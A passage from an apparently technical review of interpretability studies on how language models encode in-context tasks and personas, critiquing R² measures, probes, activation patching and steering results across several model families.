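Gemma may be an exception because a few coordinates with very large variance dominate its R². If the task means differ slightly along such a coordinate, the task subspace includes part of it, and any prompt that varies along it will have a high R². Rescaling all the coordinates to the same variance would test this. The weights identify the task in Gemma as well as in the other models, so the exception is not evidence that Gemma lacks task vectors.

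The paper also reports each R² minus the value for prose. This moves Gemma from the highest value to the lowest (0.32) and raises Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose prose value is negative, to 0.79. The subtraction helps spot a problem like Gemma's, but the result can no longer be read as a share of variance explained.

### Same words, different rule

The altered tasks keep the original input words, so if the kind of query word explained the high R², the altered prompts should score about as high as the originals. Outside Gemma, their R² is at most 0.12, so the query words alone can't explain the result.

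However, the answers in the altered examples look very strange, which could lower R² on its own. Suppose an ordinary prompt's hidden state has a squared distance from the mean of 6 inside the task subspace and 4 outside it, so R² is 0.60. If odd spelling adds 50 outside the subspace and changes nothing inside, R² falls to 0.10. The part inside seems to shrink too, because the largest weight on altered prompts is only 0.37–0.51.

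A low R² here doesn't mean that the model missed the rule. Qwen2.5-7B predicted the right next token for 33% of queries when the rule was to give the first letter, 53% when it was to capitalize the last letter, and 73% when it was to double the word. (The last figure may be generous, since just repeating "run" could give the right first token of "runrun".)

### Variance within and between tasks

A stricter control gives every task the same query. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, did this with five letter tasks, including "next letter" and "uppercase", so that "c" should lead to "d" in one and "C" in the other. They did not report R². For each pair of tasks, they computed

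ratio = average variance within the two tasks / squared distance between their means

and combined the ratios of all pairs. The two measures are closely related. For five equally spaced tasks with equal variances,

encoding R² = 0.4 / (0.4 + ratio)

where 0.4 is the variance between the five means when any two of them are one unit apart. A ratio of 0.1 corresponds to an R² of 0.80, and a ratio of 1 to an R² of 0.29.

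The ratio fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. Jiang and colleagues call these stages compression and expansion. They found the pattern in Llama 3, GPT-J and even Mamba, which has no attention heads. In an untrained model with 6.7 billion parameters, the ratio was flat. The ratio was lowest at the same layer where patching a hidden state into a prompt without examples worked best.

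The variance within each task shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Among Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, larger models had lower ratios, the opposite of the trend in the Qwen2.5 family. The two studies used different tasks and model sizes, so the effect of size on R² is still unclear.

Wrong examples raised the ratio at every layer, but accuracy hardly changed until more than 40% of the examples were wrong. Up to that point, the lowest ratio stayed below 1, so by the formula above, a model could perform nearly as well as usual when the task labels explain less than a third of the variance.

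### Evidence about a persona

Word tasks become clear after a few examples, so they are of little use for studying how hidden states change as evidence accumulates. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied a task that takes more examples to become clear in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions about whether it would make a given statement, each with a Yes or No answer that fit a persona such as psychopathy. The probability that the model's next answer also fit the persona rose along an S-shaped curve.

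Yan and colleagues used the same persona data but read the hidden state instead of the answers. Their prompts listed statements from one of three personas and ended with "Another statement about myself:". They built the task vectors from separate lists of 128 statements. The table shows the fitted weights at layer 6 for lists of psychopathy statements:

| Statements | Psychopathy | Interest in science | Agreeableness | Projection R² |
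|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

R² is 0 in the first row by construction, because the three prompts are identical and subtracting their mean activation leaves a zero vector. The task vectors sum to zero, so equal weights reproduce this vector exactly. The weights of 0.33 are therefore not evidence that the model starts out uncertain.

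With 16 statements, the correct persona has almost three times the weight of either alternative, yet R² is only 0.16. This is possible because R² also counts the part of the hidden state outside the plane of the three task vectors, which does not affect the weights. If the task vectors have equal length L and point 120 degrees apart, the part inside the plane has length (0.60 − 0.20)L = 0.40L, where 0.60 is the correct persona's weight and 0.20 is the average of the other two. Its squared length is 0.16L², so the part outside must have a squared length of about 0.84L² for R² to be 0.16.

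The part outside the plane is at right angles to it, so it doesn't affect the fitted weights. Similar variation inside the plane could change them. If the unrelated variation were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, it would move the hidden state by only about 0.02L within the plane, far less than 0.40L. Real variation is less even, so the effect on the weights is probably larger. Comparing the weights across several lists for the same persona would measure this effect directly.

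With 128 statements, the same calculation gives about 0.86L² inside the plane and 0.33L² outside. The persona's share has grown fivefold, and the rest has fallen by more than half, perhaps because the details of individual statements average out.

### Are the weights beliefs?

Yan and colleagues interpret the weights as the model's belief about which persona is speaking. The weights can't be exact probabilities, since some are negative and the weight for interest in science reaches 1.04 on lists of science statements. To check whether the weights can take intermediate values, the researchers mixed psychopathy and science statements in lists of 32. The psychopathy weight rose nearly in a straight line with the share of psychopathy statements (correlation 0.985).

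The correlation is weaker evidence of a linear relation than it looks, because a weight that jumped from 0 to 1 at the halfway point would still have a correlation of about 0.97 with the share at the seven proportions they tested. But if the relation is as close to linear as they describe, the weight does not behave as a belief about a single speaker should. Suppose that each statement is twice as likely from its own persona as from the other. A list with 24 psychopathy statements and 8 science statements then gives odds of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000 to 1, for psychopathy. The belief should therefore jump at the halfway point, while an estimate of the mixture, or a simple average of the statements' content, would rise steadily.

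Averaging could also explain why the pattern appears so early. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the weight on the correct persona reaches 0.955 at layer 1, after a single round of attention. Yan and colleagues argue that this fits their account, because a pooled summary of the statements is enough to identify the persona. But a pooled summary of the vocabulary would also separate statements about science from statements about manipulating people. Fitting the same weights to word counts, or to hidden states from an untrained network, would show how much the vocabulary contributes.

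They also repeated the analysis in the question-and-answer format, with five personas. In Llama, the weight on the persona in the context rose from 0.20 to about 0.70. This weight's correlation with the log-odds of a persona-consistent answer was 0.92 in Llama and 0.97 in Qwen. These correlations are across nine context lengths, and both quantities rise with length, so a high correlation was likely even if the two had little else in common. Comparing different personas or questions at the same length would be a better test.

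### A probe that depends on the kind of instruction

Wording can also limit a probe that works well on held-out prompts. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) combined 100 writing assignments, such as a résumé, with five kinds of instruction, such as avoiding certain words. They trained linear probes on four models to predict whether the response would obey the instruction. Probes on the hidden state just before the response began had an AUROC of 0.74–0.88 on new assignments but only 0.50–0.56 on a new kind of instruction. Training on 25 kinds of instruction gave similar results.

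The probes may have learned to recognize each kind of instruction and how often the model obeys it. If a model always obeys one kind and obeys another half the time, a probe that detects only the kind has an AUROC of 0.83 on equal numbers of both, but what it has learned doesn't help it predict success on a new kind. Success rates did differ in this study, since one model always obeyed the instruction to use a keyword a certain number of times.

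Heo and colleagues also rewrote 20 prompts to see what moved hidden states along the probe's direction. Rephrasing a prompt matched the direction more closely than making the instruction easier or the task more familiar. Steering along the probe's direction raised the share of instructions followed by 2–6 percentage points, whereas steering along random directions lowered it by 2–8 points. The probe's direction therefore has some effect on the output, but it doesn't seem to be a general signal for following instructions.

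### Interventions in larger and newer models

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, combined an intervention with a good control for wording and length. They gave Llama-3-8B 12 examples of one of 34 relations, such as country to capital, and then broke the rule, for instance by shuffling the answers. The broken prompts had the same format, length and token statistics, but accuracy fell from 66.0% to 40.0%. At layer 30 of 32, the researchers copied parts of the hidden state from the intact prompt into the broken one:

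| Part copied | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40.0% |
| Task-aligned subspace | 73 | 60.5% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% |
| Whole hidden state | 4,096 | 65.5% |

The small subspace restores 79% of the lost accuracy, but it may encode the answer instead of the task. Both prompts have the same query, and the hidden state two layers before the end probably already encodes the answer, "Paris". Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query to avoid this problem.

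Patching had almost no effect up to layer 14, although R² for word tasks in the same model peaks at layer 13. This doesn't show that the task information at layer 13 is unused, because later attention heads can still attend to the broken examples and overwrite that information.

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.1 70B, on naming the thing that a phrase describes. After they corrupted the examples, patching a subspace around layer 40 of 80 restored about 90% of the lost log-probability of the right word. But they built this subspace from differences between the things described, such as the moon, rather than between tasks, so the experiment supports a role for the answer's representation more than for a task direction.

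Results on word tasks may not extend to harder ones. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) show that the examples change each attention head's output in two ways:

output with examples = w × (output with the examples blocked) + b

Here w is the share of the head's attention that doesn't go to the examples, and b is what the head copies from them. Adding a fixed vector can imitate b, but it can't rescale what the head takes from the query. In four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, methods that add fixed vectors recovered much of the benefit of examples on simple tasks but fell short on multi-step reasoning.

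For personas, Bigelow and colleagues did steer the model, by adding difference-of-means vectors to Llama's hidden states. This shifted the S-shaped curve, so the model needed more or fewer examples before its answers fit the persona. A formula that adds the effects of steering and examples on the log-odds predicted the answers at new steering strengths, with a correlation of 0.98.

This supports the claim that a persona vector can control Yes and No answers, but it doesn't test the weights in the persona table. Yan and colleagues call their evidence from pretrained models observational and say that causal tests, including steering along the persona vectors, remain to be done. One test would be to set the persona weights by hand, as they did with the task weights in their small models, and see whether the model's next statement changes to match. Another would be to remove the plane and see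 whether the model depends on it.
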